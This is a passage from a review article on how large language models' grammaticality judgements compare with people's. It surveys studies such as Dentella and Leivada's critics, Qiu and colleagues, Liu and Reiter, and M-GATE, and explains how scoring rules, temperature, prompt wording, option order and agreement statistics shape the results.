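The team also compared the size of the probability differences with the human data. The lower a sentence's surprisal was relative to its counterpart, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. Squaring these correlations shows that the surprisal differences account for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between sentences. Part of this agreement arises because half of the sentences are grammatical, and people mostly accepted those while the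 models mostly preferred them. The overall correlation does not show whether the models' preferences also match people's finer distinctions among the grammatical sentences or among the ungrammatical ones.

Leivada and colleagues object that this is no longer a re-evaluation of their study. More than half of the sentences are new, and sentences are now compared in pairs instead of judged singly, though people can judge a sentence without seeing a counterpart. The new sentences matter little because they serve as controls for the old ones, but the change to pairs does matter. When the critics looked for a single cut-off in surprisal that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even the best one sorted only 58% to 60% of them correctly. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that there is no reason to expect such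 a cut-off, because a sentence's probability also depends on its meaning.

The critics suggest that models may instead agree with people merely because training text contains more well-formed sentences, which leads models to assign such sentences higher probabilities. But few of these particular sentences can be common in any text, so a model that prefers the right one must have learned something more general than the sentence itself. That could still be a pattern of frequent word sequences instead of a rule. In their follow-up study, Dentella and colleagues add that assigning a sentence a low probability is not the same as recognising it as wrong, because it is the researcher who equates improbable with ungrammatical.

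Leivada and colleagues also point out a gap in the evidence: Hu's team measured probabilities only in the davinci models and collected only verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI no longer supplied the necessary probabilities for most of its models. The response therefore takes its good probabilities from the davinci models, whose verdicts were poor, and its good verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose probabilities nobody outside OpenAI could examine.

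### The same task or an equally easy one

Much of the exchange is about what "human-like" requires. Leivada and colleagues hold that people and models must do the same task and be scored by the same rules. They argue that even a good score would not make a model human-like unless it also reached its answers by reasoning similar to people's, just as showing the right time once a day does not mean a clock works.

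Hu and Frank borrow a different standard from research on children. A young child may know something and still fail a test of it because the question is confusing or the answer is hard to express. Psychologists call these obstacles task demands and try to remove them before concluding that a child lacks an ability. Asking a model about grammar tests more than its grammatical ability, because the model must also interpret the question and put its answer in the requested form. Comparing probabilities avoids both of these extra steps.

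To test the idea, Hu and Frank gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, sentence pairs from BLiMP and pairs made from the original 80 sentences. The models generally did better when the researchers compared the sentences' probabilities than when they asked the models which sentence was "more grammatically correct". The difference tended to shrink as models grew, as expected if larger models handle task demands better. But in two of the five model families, accuracy on the prompted question stayed close to chance at every size.

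Leivada and colleagues reply that judging sentences is extremely easy for people, and that nobody can read probabilities directly from a human brain. They think a comparison between people and models cannot rest on a measure that exists for only one of them. But the fact that people find the task easy is not evidence that models do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give two conditions for discounting an obstacle: it must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability under study. They think that answering questions about grammar meets both conditions if the ability is keeping track of which sentences are grammatical. But the original team wanted to know whether models can recognise an ungrammatical sentence as such, and answering the question is hardly independent of that ability.

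Millière and Rathkopf also reject the demand that models reason as people do. They argue that a model can add if it has learned a general method of addition, even if people use a different method. This argument gives more support to the claim that models know grammar than to the claim that they know it as people do.

Even giving people and models the same task can be hard. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment on agreement in nested clauses in which people outperformed models. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. Rakshit and colleagues instead changed the conditions for people. In their comprehension test, participants who could look back at the statements while answering were right 85% of the time, and those who saw the question only afterwards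 were right 73% of the time. GPT-4 scored between the two, so it beat only the people who couldn't reread. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the comparison without rereading because people normally take in language once, in order. One could argue for the other comparison because a model always has the whole text available.

The standard of equal ease is open to the original team's earlier objection that no failure could then count against a model. To answer it, researchers need independent evidence that a failure comes from the question and not from a lack of grammar. *Large language models have learned to use language* gives some such evidence. Base models appear unable to give explicit grammaticality judgements, but they can separate grammar from meaning after further training on a small set of instructions that contains no such judgements. The grammar must then come from the earlier training,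 and the model learns from the instructions how to answer questions about it.

This defence is weaker for the models at the centre of the dispute. Davinci2 and davinci3 had already been instruction-tuned, and they still gave poor judgements with the prompt that people had seen. Their probabilities support the claim that they had learned many of the grammatical contrasts, but not the claim that they could judge sentences as people do.

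Some of the changes that Hu's team and its critics made alter what a model answers, others alter only how researchers count its answers, and the change of measure eliminates verdicts.

| Difference | What it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format: C or N instead of free text | The verdict | No yes-bias except in davinci2; both davinci models still near chance |
| Model: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | The verdict | Accuracy above the human participants' on the original key |
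| Coding of stray replies | Only the count | Small; people ahead of the davinci models, behind the newer ones |
| Answer key: accepting singular "themselves" or disputed adverb orders | Only the count | Higher scores for any judge that accepts these sentences |
| Measure: probabilities within pairs | Replaces the verdict | Davinci models near ceiling except on centre embedding |

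## How accurate are the verdicts of newer models?

Given pairs of sentences from linguists' articles, recent models pick the better one about as often as people do, or more often. The best models also catch most of the easier grammatical errors in a test of 30 languages. They are right only about two thirds of the time on sentences that linguists wrote to fool language models. Accuracy has clearly risen since the first large test, but it varies too much between tests for one figure to summarize it.

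### ChatGPT-4 and its predecessors

In their 2024 follow-up, Dentella and colleagues tested whether larger models would do better. They asked ChatGPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, the original question about the 40 sentences on anaphora, centre embedding, comparatives and negative polarity. They repeated the question ten times per sentence, which gave 1,200 verdicts in total when combined with the answers they already had from ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 did worse, with no significant difference between them.

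ChatGPT-4 accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences and rejected about 67% of the ungrammatical ones. These rates give a d' of about 1.96, far above the earlier ChatGPT's 0.45 on the full set of sentences. The bias towards answering "yes" had weakened, but ChatGPT-4 still answered "yes" about 63% of the time, and its bias score c is about −0.54. The team reports that the bias had gone, on the grounds that ChatGPT-4 beat chance on ungrammatical sentences. People were still better at rejecting ungrammatical sentences and slightly more stable, changing their answer in 9.6% of cases compared with 12.5% for ChatGPT-4.

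The comparison can't show that size caused the improvement. The team puts ChatGPT-4 at 1.5 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed, and the three models differed in many ways besides size. ChatGPT-4 and Bard were also tested after the sentences had gone online.

### Agreement with linguists

Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, tested a version of ChatGPT from February 2023, the month when Dentella's team recorded an accuracy of 57%. They used the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences and all three tasks from the experiment by Sprouse's team. After removing duplicates, they had 148 constructions with eight sentence pairs each. They told ChatGPT to act as a linguist and presented each item in 50 separate sessions.

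In the forced choice, ChatGPT picked the better sentence 88% of the time, and people did so 89% of the time. The gap between 57% and 88% for nearly the same chatbot comes from the different task and sentences. A tendency to say "yes" cannot affect a forced choice, and the model only has to rank one sentence above the other.

Qiu and colleagues also counted the constructions on which ChatGPT agreed with the linguists. Agreement ranged from 73% to 95%, depending mostly on the statistical method. On the seven-point scale, ChatGPT gave the good sentences a higher average rating than the bad ones for 141 of the 148 constructions (95%). When the team counted only differences that would probably hold for new sentences of the same kind, the number fell to 111 (75%). For magnitude estimation, the same two methods gave 94% and 73%. The team prefers the forced-choice figure, which is 89% for ChatGPT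 and 91% for humans.

ChatGPT and people had similar total scores but made different mistakes. Their success rates on individual pairs had a correlation of only 0.39. In more than 90% of sessions, ChatGPT preferred "The teacher spoke together after class" to "The teacher and principal spoke together after class", while over 90% of people chose the sentence with two speakers. It also preferred "Who asked who the hell out?" to "Who the hell asked who out?". ChatGPT made these errors consistently, so asking again would not have revealed them. However, each pair appeared in only one order, so a preference for the sentence in one position could have contributed to some of the errors.

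### Five models on the same sentences

Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, repeated the forced choice with five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model judged each of the 1,184 pairs in 50 sessions, at a temperature of 0.5, with the prompt Qiu's team had written. The human data came from 307 of the people Sprouse's team had recruited.

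Human accuracy centred on about 93%, and most of the models scored higher. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS and Claude chose the better sentence nearly every time for most pairs. Llama was close to the human level, and GPT-3.5 was less accurate and more erratic. The human figure is higher than the 89% that Qiu's team calculated from the same experiment, probably because Liu and Reiter averaged over grammatical categories of very unequal size. In a forced choice, a model has to reject one sentence of every pair, so the models' high scores cannot reflect the tendency towards "over-acceptance" that Liu and Reiter describe.

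To compare areas of grammar, they sorted the constructions into BLiMP's 12 categories, with help from two language models and a doctoral student. The table shows the categories with the most notable results.

| Category | Constructions | Worse sentence | Better sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3 | Some frogs and a fish is in the pond. | Some frogs and a fish are in the pond. | Models close to people |
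| Islands | 11 | Who do you wonder which picture of is on sale? | You wonder which picture of Marge is on sale. | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS and Claude above people |
| Ellipsis | 16 | Sandy plays the guitar better than Betsy the harmonica. | Sandy plays the guitar better than Betsy does. | Hardest for people, at about 80% |
| Quantifiers | 3 | All the men seem to have all eaten supper. | The men seem to have all eaten supper. | Some models above people, but uneven |
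| Binding | 7 | Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of herself. | Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself. | Weakest for the models |

Binding concerns what a pronoun or a reflexive such as "herself" may refer to. Jack is asking for permission, so he is the one who would do the caring, and the reflexive has to be "himself". Liu and Reiter suggest that models choose "herself" because Sally is the nearer name. Another possible explanation is that models extend the usual pattern of "ask", as in "Jack asked Sally to leave", where Sally is the one who would leave. If so, they are missing an exception to a rule rather than ignoring sentence structure.

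The differences between categories are at most suggestive. Agreement and quantifiers have only three constructions each, and 49 of the 148 constructions fit none of the categories. The sentences also come from a journal that marks the ungrammatical ones with an asterisk, so the models may have seen some of these judgements in training.

### Why a higher score can mean less resemblance

Liu and Reiter wanted to know whether models could stand in for human participants. Near-perfect accuracy is a defect for this purpose, because a good stand-in should do worse on some sentences than on others, as people do. Liu and Reiter therefore used the Wasserstein distance to compare the spread of the models' scores with the spread of people's scores. If each set of scores is pictured as a pile of earth along a line from 0 to 1, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other,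 counting both how much earth moves and how far. It is zero if the piles are identical.

The distance between two lists of equal length is the average gap between their scores after both lists are sorted and paired in order. Suppose people score 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in three categories. A model that scores 0.99 in all three is more accurate than people, but the gaps are 0.19, 0.07 and 0.01, so its distance from them is 0.09. A model that scores 0.78, 0.90 and 0.98 is less accurate than people, yet its distance is only about 0.013.

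Claude, which had some of the highest scores, was the furthest from people by this measure, with a distance of 0.042. The distance was 0.038 for GPT-4o, 0.023 for GPT-3.5, 0.021 for GPT-OSS and 0.019 for Llama. All five values are below 0.05, the limit that Liu and Reiter set for "highly similar" distributions. When they compared scores for individual pairs within each category, the distance exceeded 0.10 for every model on binding and for every model except GPT-3.5 on quantifiers.

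The measure has a serious weakness as a test of resemblance, because sorting the scores discards which category each one belongs to. A model that scored 0.80 on binding and 0.98 on ellipsis would perfectly match people who scored 0.98 on binding and 0.80 on ellipsis. Something similar happened here, since ellipsis was hardest for people and binding was hardest for the models. Llama's small distance shows that its scores are spread out much as people's are, but not that it does poorly on the same sentences.

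The temperature of 0.5 also pushes scores towards the extremes. A model that would choose the better sentence 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 chooses it about 94% of the time at 0.5. Human scores of 80% usually come from disagreement between individuals. Fifty sessions with one model are more like asking one person fifty times than surveying fifty people, so part of the difference between Claude and the human group may come from the design of the experiment.

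### Three prompts

Liu and Reiter repeated the whole experiment with two shorter prompts. One dropped most of the explanation and called the model "a participant in a linguistic experiment" instead of a linguist. The other used the same short text, split between the system message, which sets up a chatbot's task, and the user's message. Accuracy in each category barely changed, and neither the linguist role nor the longer instructions helped consistently.

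Claude's distance from people rose from 0.042 with the long prompt to 0.052 and 0.050 with the short ones. For GPT-OSS the values were 0.021, 0.025 and 0.021, and for Llama 0.019, 0.020 and 0.015. The published figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are identical under both short prompts, which looks like a copying error, so only the other three models' results are usable. All the prompts asked for the "more grammatically acceptable" sentence of a pair. The experiment shows that verdicts stay similar when the prompt's role and length change, but it did not vary the question or the answer format.

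### Sentences written to fool models

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test from the language-services company RWS, covers the most recent models. Each model gave yes/no verdicts on 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, and half of the sentences contained an error. The test included 53 models, the newest from June 2026. No published test of grammaticality verdicts appears to cover the stronger models released since.

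Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences and tested them on five mid-range models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. A sentence qualified only if at least two of the five models misjudged it, and the team then kept the hardest. The test items remain private, so the answers are unlikely to be in models' training data.

The team scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 for guessing and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The two best models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 0.36, with about 68% of their verdicts correct. Of the 53 models, 29 scored at or below chance even with their best settings. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did well on the journal's sentences but were among the lowest scorers here, as expected, since these sentences were chosen because such models get them wrong.

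Burkert and colleagues also gave five model configurations 541 sentences that had not made it into the test:

| Model | Easier sentences | Hardest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

On a balanced set, 0.94 corresponds to about 97% correct. For this set, the team included only sentences that at most one of the five mid-range models had misjudged, though it describes them as free of adversarial selection. The set therefore has too many easy items, and the main test has too many hard ones, so a random sample of the linguists' sentences would probably give scores somewhere in between.

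The answer key follows language academies and similar authorities, so it measures correctness by prescriptive rules. The English items include the subjunctive in "it is important that he go", which many speakers replace with "goes". Native speakers also often make many of the errors tested in other languages. A model that accepts these errors may have learned how people write. Without a human comparison, it is impossible to say how many native speakers would do better.

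The models were again biased towards accepting sentences. They reported an error only 45% of the time, although half of the sentences had one. A preference for the word "yes" cannot explain this, because the question was whether the sentence had "any grammar or spelling issues", and a model had to answer "no" to accept it. The bias was much weaker than in the first large test, and the two leading models did not share it. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the sentences with errors, but also 42% of the correct ones.

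### Reasoning and repeated runs

In M-GATE, models usually did better when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.5 scored −0.07 without reasoning, 0.16 with a medium amount and 0.18 with a high amount. But xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 60% correct to 49% with reasoning, and two Mistral models had similar drops. All three translated better with reasoning, so it had not made them worse at the languages in general.

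*Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models often paraphrase or translate a sentence before judging it. This could cause such losses, because the new version may no longer contain the feature being tested. For example, a model that silently corrects "The cats annoys Tim" while restating it will find no error. M-GATE scores only the final answer, so it is unknown whether this happened with Grok and the Mistral models.

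Burkert and colleagues also ran the test three times at each model's default temperature. Within one language, a model's best and worst runs typically differed by 22 percentage points. The team attributes this gap to instability in the models, but random sampling cannot fully explain it. The models received each sentence separately, and even pure guessing would produce a gap of only about ten points. Something else probably changed between runs, such as the model version or the way its provider ran it. The scores reported above come from runs at temperature zero where the model allowed that setting.

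### Languages other than English

M-GATE's scores are not comparable between languages because each language has its own sentences. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used a more uniform test, with sentence pairs in 101 languages. The two sentences in each pair differ only in agreement, such as a singular or plural verb. They tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, with reasoning switched off. They asked the models in English which sentence was grammatically correct and had them answer "1" or "2".

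Average accuracy for the largest instruction-tuned model in each family was 82% for Gemma 4, 80% for Qwen 3.5, 74% for Gemma 3, 69% for Qwen 3, 57% for Llama 3 and 55% for TinyAya. The last two did little better than guessing, but they were also much smaller than the others. Even Gemma 4's accuracy varied widely across languages, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The languages included ancient ones such as Gothic and Hittite, which have left very little text to learn from. Chen and Jumelet found that sentence probabilities indicate grammaticality much more reliably in languages with more text online. They also found that the models' answers were measurably less accurate than these probabilities only in languages with plenty of text, because in the others even the probabilities were not far above chance.

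A model can also handle a construction well in one language and badly in another. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) had GPT-4 rate English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. One construction was tested with questions like "Which book did John read and Mary review?", where "which book" is the object of both verbs. Adding "it" after "read" makes the question ungrammatical. For this construction, GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones on 83% of the English items and 29% of the Norwegian ones. The study had only 80 sets of sentences across two languages and three constructions, so each percentage is based on a handful of examples. Some of the Norwegian sentences were also odd in meaning, which could have lowered their ratings even when they were grammatical.

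## Which choices in asking and scoring change the result?

Two studies of the same model can disagree for four reasons. The model's answers are drawn partly at random, and the researchers may word the question differently, require a different answer format, or use a different scoring rule. Changing only the scoring rule can change the result.

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether each of two sentences is grammatical. The probability of "yes" is 0.95 for the grammatical sentence and 0.80 for its ungrammatical counterpart, and the remaining probability goes to "no". The table shows three common ways to score the model.

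| Scoring rule | Good sentence | Bad sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the likelier answer | "Yes", right | "Yes", wrong | 50% |
| Draw an answer at temperature 1 | Right 95% of the time | Right 20% of the time | 57.5% on average |
| Compare the two "yes" probabilities | 0.95, the higher | 0.80, the lower | 100% (pair correct) |

If the researcher samples answers, the expected accuracy is (0.95 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.575, and two successive answers to the bad sentence differ with probability 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.32. Three papers on the same unchanged model could therefore report that it is perfectly stable and cannot detect the error, that it is erratic and slightly better than chance, and that it tells the sentences apart. The numbers are realistic, since davinci3 accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones in the first large test.

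Comparing the two "yes" probabilities removes the yes-bias because it amounts to choosing a new cut-off for every pair. A fixed cut-off of 0.9 would separate the two sentences above but reject both sentences in a pair with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.60, which the comparison also counts as correct. The comparison gives full credit for a difference of any size. A correct result shows that the error affects the model's answer, but a user who asks about the bad sentence alone will still usually get a "yes".

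Temperature also affects the result. Lowering it from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to 0.997 for the good sentence and 0.941 for the bad one. Expected accuracy falls to 52.8%, and the chance that two successive answers to the bad sentence differ falls from 32% to 11%. d' depends on temperature too. Over many pairs with these probabilities, it would be 0.80 at T = 1 and 1.21 at T = 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the model would answer "yes" to everything, and d' could not be calculated.

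### Two scoring rules for one kind of question

Two studies of BLiMP sentences differ in this way. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) asked about each sentence separately, using the phrase "a good sentence of English", and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the right answer, "Yes" or "No", a higher probability than the wrong one. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which is 50% in the worked example. When the study used sentence probabilities, however, it compared the two sentences in each pair. A bias towards "Yes" could therefore lower only the score for the question.

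Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, also asked about single sentences but compared the probability of "Yes" for the two sentences in each pair. With this method, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 88.9% on BLiMP and the base model Qwen2 scored 89.0%, slightly above the 88.6% for individual people. They concluded, contrary to the earlier study, that prompting can be highly effective. But the two studies also used different models and wording, so we can't tell from their results how much of the disagreement came from the scoring rule.

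### Reading the answer from its first token

Both studies took the model's answer from the probabilities of the first token after the question. This is reliable only if the reply would begin with "Yes" or "No". Suppose the most probable first token is "The", at 0.90, while "Yes" has 0.06 and "No" has 0.04. A researcher who compares only "Yes" and "No" would record "Yes", with a 60% share, although the model might have written "The sentence is ungrammatical".

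*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions heavily misrepresented the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote. The probabilities were also more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased towards particular options than the written answers were. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust to changes in the questions. Mistral was the only tested model for which the two methods were about equally robust when they gave the same answers.

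The mismatch may be smaller for grammar. *My Answer is C* found first-token scores especially doubtful for sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to answer, and a question about verb agreement gives it little reason to refuse. But models also ignore the requested format in grammar tests. When Ide and colleagues asked for "A" or "B", many replies were neither, so they used software that allowed only those two letters. This makes every reply usable but does not show what the model would have written freely. If each letter is a single token, it is equivalent to comparing the letters' first-token probabilities. When a model reasons before it answers, the first token is usually part of the reasoning, so researchers have to read the final answer.

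### The order and labels of the options

A forced choice avoids the yes-bias, but a preference for one position or label can affect the result. Suppose a model picks the grammatical sentence 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. A study that always puts the grammatical sentence first will report 90% accuracy, one that always puts it second will report 60%, and one that uses both orders equally will report 75%.

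Ide's team randomised the order and still found that a preference for one letter partly explained the models' weak results when answering "A" or "B". Randomising stops such a preference from inflating the average score, but the preference can still make individual verdicts wrong. *Explain-then-Process* ran every pair three times, with the grammatical sentence first, then second, then in a random position, and averaged the results. A model that always answered "A" would score 100%, 0% and about 50% in the three runs, averaging to chance.

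*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested models that judge text, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot replies. An earlier version of the test, withdrawn after review, always put the correct option first, so a model that always answered "A" looked perfect. The new version shows every pair in both orders. Across models, the median share of "A" answers was 51.8% in one task and 50.4% in another, so few of the models tested seem to have a strong general preference for the first option.

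Option labels can affect the result even when the order does not change. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, reports that personality questionnaires produce different profiles depending on whether letters or numbers mark the options. The review classes such effects as failures of parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between two versions of a test. In grammaticality judgements, for example, davinci3's yes-bias disappeared when it had to answer with C or N.

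### The language of the question

A researcher can also put the question in one language and the sentences in another. Behzad, Zeldes and Schneider (2024), in *To Ask LLMs about English Grammaticality, Prompt Them in a Different Language*, did this with 250 pairs of English sentences from learners' writing, each pair made up of a sentence with an error and its corrected version. After seeing four solved examples, the models had to choose the sentence that was "more grammatical and native-like".

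| Language of the question | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| German | 80.0% | 75.2% |
| Russian | 76.0% | 77.6% |
| Ukrainian | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Korean | 74.8% | 72.0% |

Both models did worst when the question was in English, the main language of their training data. The team ran each experiment only once. With 250 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about three percentage points, so GPT-4's gain of 12 points in Ukrainian is unlikely to be due to chance, but Llama's gain of 2.8 points in Korean could be.

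Behzad and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning in English consists mostly of tasks unrelated to grammar, so a model is less likely to treat an English prompt as a question about language. They did not test this. Another possibility is that the language affects how often a model gives a usable answer. When both the question and the sentences were in Korean, GPT-4 scored 42.8%, and its answers matched Llama's in 23.1% of cases. Two models guessing independently between two options would agree about half the time, so such low agreement would make more sense if many replies fitted neither option and were counted as wrong.

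In M-GATE, Burkert and colleagues asked all their questions in English, partly because instructions that were in the language of the sentence but requested an answer in English led to more replies that their software couldn't interpret. No single language worked best in the experiment by Behzad's team. For Ukrainian sentences, GPT-4 was most accurate when the question was in Russian, at 62.4%, compared with 60.0% in either English or Ukrainian. These results are a reason to report the language of the prompt, but not to avoid English in general.

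### The wording of the question

Rewording a grammar question often has only a small effect on average accuracy. Ide's team wrote five versions of each prompt and reported the spread in accuracy across them on BLiMP. Depending on the model, the spread was 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points for the yes/no question and 0.3 to 4.3 points for the choice between A and B. Liu and Reiter also found little difference between their three forced-choice prompts.

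Adding information can have a much larger effect. *Explain-then-Process* put an explanation of a grammatical rule before the question and tested GPT-4o on the BLiMP categories that were hardest for it. Accuracy averaged 90.2% with an explanation of the relevant rule and 75.8% with an explanation of an unrelated one. It was only 77.8% when the prompt contained explanations for all the tested constructions, including the relevant one. Asking a model to reason step by step can lower accuracy. On one type of Chinese question, GPT-3.5 was right only 16.7% of the time when it reasoned without an explanation, which is far below chance.

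Some rewordings reverse what "yes" means. In M-GATE, "yes" marks a sentence as bad. Burkert and colleagues mentioned spelling as well as grammar in the question so that a model would not answer "no" because it regarded an error as a typing mistake. To compare these answers with answers to "Is this sentence grammatical?", a researcher would have to reverse one set. Even then, a model that tends to say "yes" would look strict on the M-GATE question and lenient on the other.

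*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about the ordinary meaning of words, using nine versions of each question, some with a negation or with the options reversed. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and an item (0.43%) produced the same judgement in every version. The models were not necessarily guessing, even though nine tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way about as often (0.39%). A single version that regularly reverses a model's judgement is enough to make almost every item inconsistent.

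The first version of JudgeSense had a question of this kind, in which "no" meant that a statement was accurate. The scoring ignored the reversal, so a model that answered both versions of the question correctly counted as inconsistent. The team recognised that the test was at fault because the measured inconsistency was almost the same for every model.

### Separating rewording from chance

A model that changes its answer after a rewording might also have changed it if the question had stayed the same. To find out, a researcher has to ask the original question twice. In the invented example below, a model judges five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences twice with wording A and then once with wording B.

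| Run | Grammatical sentences 1–5 | Ungrammatical sentences 6–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | Y Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y N N | 70% |
| Wording A again | Y Y Y Y Y | Y N Y N N | 80% |
| Wording B | Y Y Y Y N | Y Y N N N | 70% |

Only the verdict on sentence 7 changed between the two runs of wording A, so stability is 90%. Consistency across prompts is the share of sentences with the same verdict under A and B. The verdicts on sentences 5 and 8 changed, so it is 80%. Rewording reduced agreement by ten percentage points more than repetition did. Accuracy is 70% with either wording because one change introduced an error and the other corrected one. Changes of this sort could also have occurred in Liu and Reiter's experiment, even though its averages were steady.

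Both percentages include agreement that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it with the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated. The model said "yes" to 80% of the sentences with wording A and to 60% with wording B. Expected agreement is the chance of two yeses plus the chance of two noes, or 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55. The same calculation for the two runs of wording A gives 0.74.

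The correction matters most when a model has a strong yes-bias. If two sets of verdicts agree on 91% of the sentences, kappa is 0.82 when half of the answers in each set are "yes", but only 0.39 when 92% are. If a model always says "yes", its verdicts agree perfectly, but kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

### How much rewording matters for models as judges

Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the comparison with repeated prompts to 25 models and 880 items. They gave the models each item in two wordings and repeated each wording once. In the task most like a grammaticality judgement, the models judged whether a statement was true. One wording was "Is this statement factually correct?" and another was "Is the following statement accurate?", and both required "yes" or "no".

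On this task, agreement was on average 5.7 percentage points lower when the prompt was reworded than when it was repeated. The gap ranged from 1.2 to 14.0 points across the models whose answers were stable enough to interpret. It was 4.5 points when models picked the better of two replies and 3.4 when they picked the more relevant of two passages, but 18.1 when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Merging those ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the gap to 7.4 points, so most of it came from having more answers to choose from. Acceptability ratings on a seven-point scale would probably look less consistent than yes/no verdicts for the same reason.

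A small loss can also result from low stability. When the team tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 directly on the true-or-false task, its answers agreed 100% of the time when a question was repeated and 95.6% of the time when it was reworded. When software ran the model as an agent, the figures were 91.0% and 90.0%. The loss shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0 even though the answers were less consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the loss when agreement on repetition is below 90%.

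The loss in agreement depends on temperature. If the probability of "yes" is p with one wording and q with the other, the expected change in agreement is −(p − q)². With p = 0.55 and q = 0.45 at a temperature of 1, the loss is one percentage point. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers "yes" to the first wording and "no" to the second, so the loss is 100 points. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.80, the loss is 2.25 points at a temperature of 1 and none at zero. Because the square is never negative, some loss is unsurprising, and the important result is its size. JudgeSense ran all but one of its models at a temperature of zero.

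Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a much larger effect. They gave five models five wordings of each question, at a temperature close to zero, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers. Repeating one prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across wordings, kappa was 0.24 according to the paper's text, but the values in its results table average 0.40. Even 0.40 is a steep drop, whereas ten people who judged similar material with the different wordings reached 0.80.

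Part of the drop may reflect real differences in meaning. One wording of the question uses "understandable" and another uses "clear and easy to comprehend". A reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful judge could answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. In a separate test on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that changing the prompt reversed some majority verdicts, but one of its two prompts also added step-by-step instructions. Grammar questions have the same problem, because "grammatical", "acceptable" and "native-like" are not synonyms. A centre-embedded sentence may deserve a different answer to each.

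Neither large study tested grammar, so their percentages are at best a rough guide to grammaticality verdicts. JudgeSense included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that its paired wordings meant the same thing. The method of comparing a reworded prompt with an exact repetition still applies to grammar, as does the warning that raw agreement makes a model biased towards answering yes look consistent.

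Subasic and colleagues recommend asking with several wordings and keeping an answer only if more than half of them produce it. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human scores to 0.63, compared with 0.47 when they always took the most frequent answer. But the majority rule discards items where no answer has a majority, which are probably the hardest, so the two correlations are not directly comparable. With five wordings of a yes/no question, one answer always has a majority, so the rule discards nothing. Voting over wordings, like voting over repetitions, also cannot correct a yes-bias that all the wordings share.

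## Do a model's verdicts agree with the probabilities it assigns to sentences?

A model's verdicts agree only loosely with its sentence probabilities. In models from 2023 and earlier, the probabilities picked out the grammatical sentence of a pair more often than the verdicts did. In many large instruction-tuned models, the verdicts are now more accurate. Even equally accurate methods can disagree. If each judges 80% of the pairs correctly, they can differ on as many as 40%, because they may fail on different pairs. When Song and colleagues compared the methods pair by pair, kappa was only about 0.25.

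### The first systematic comparison

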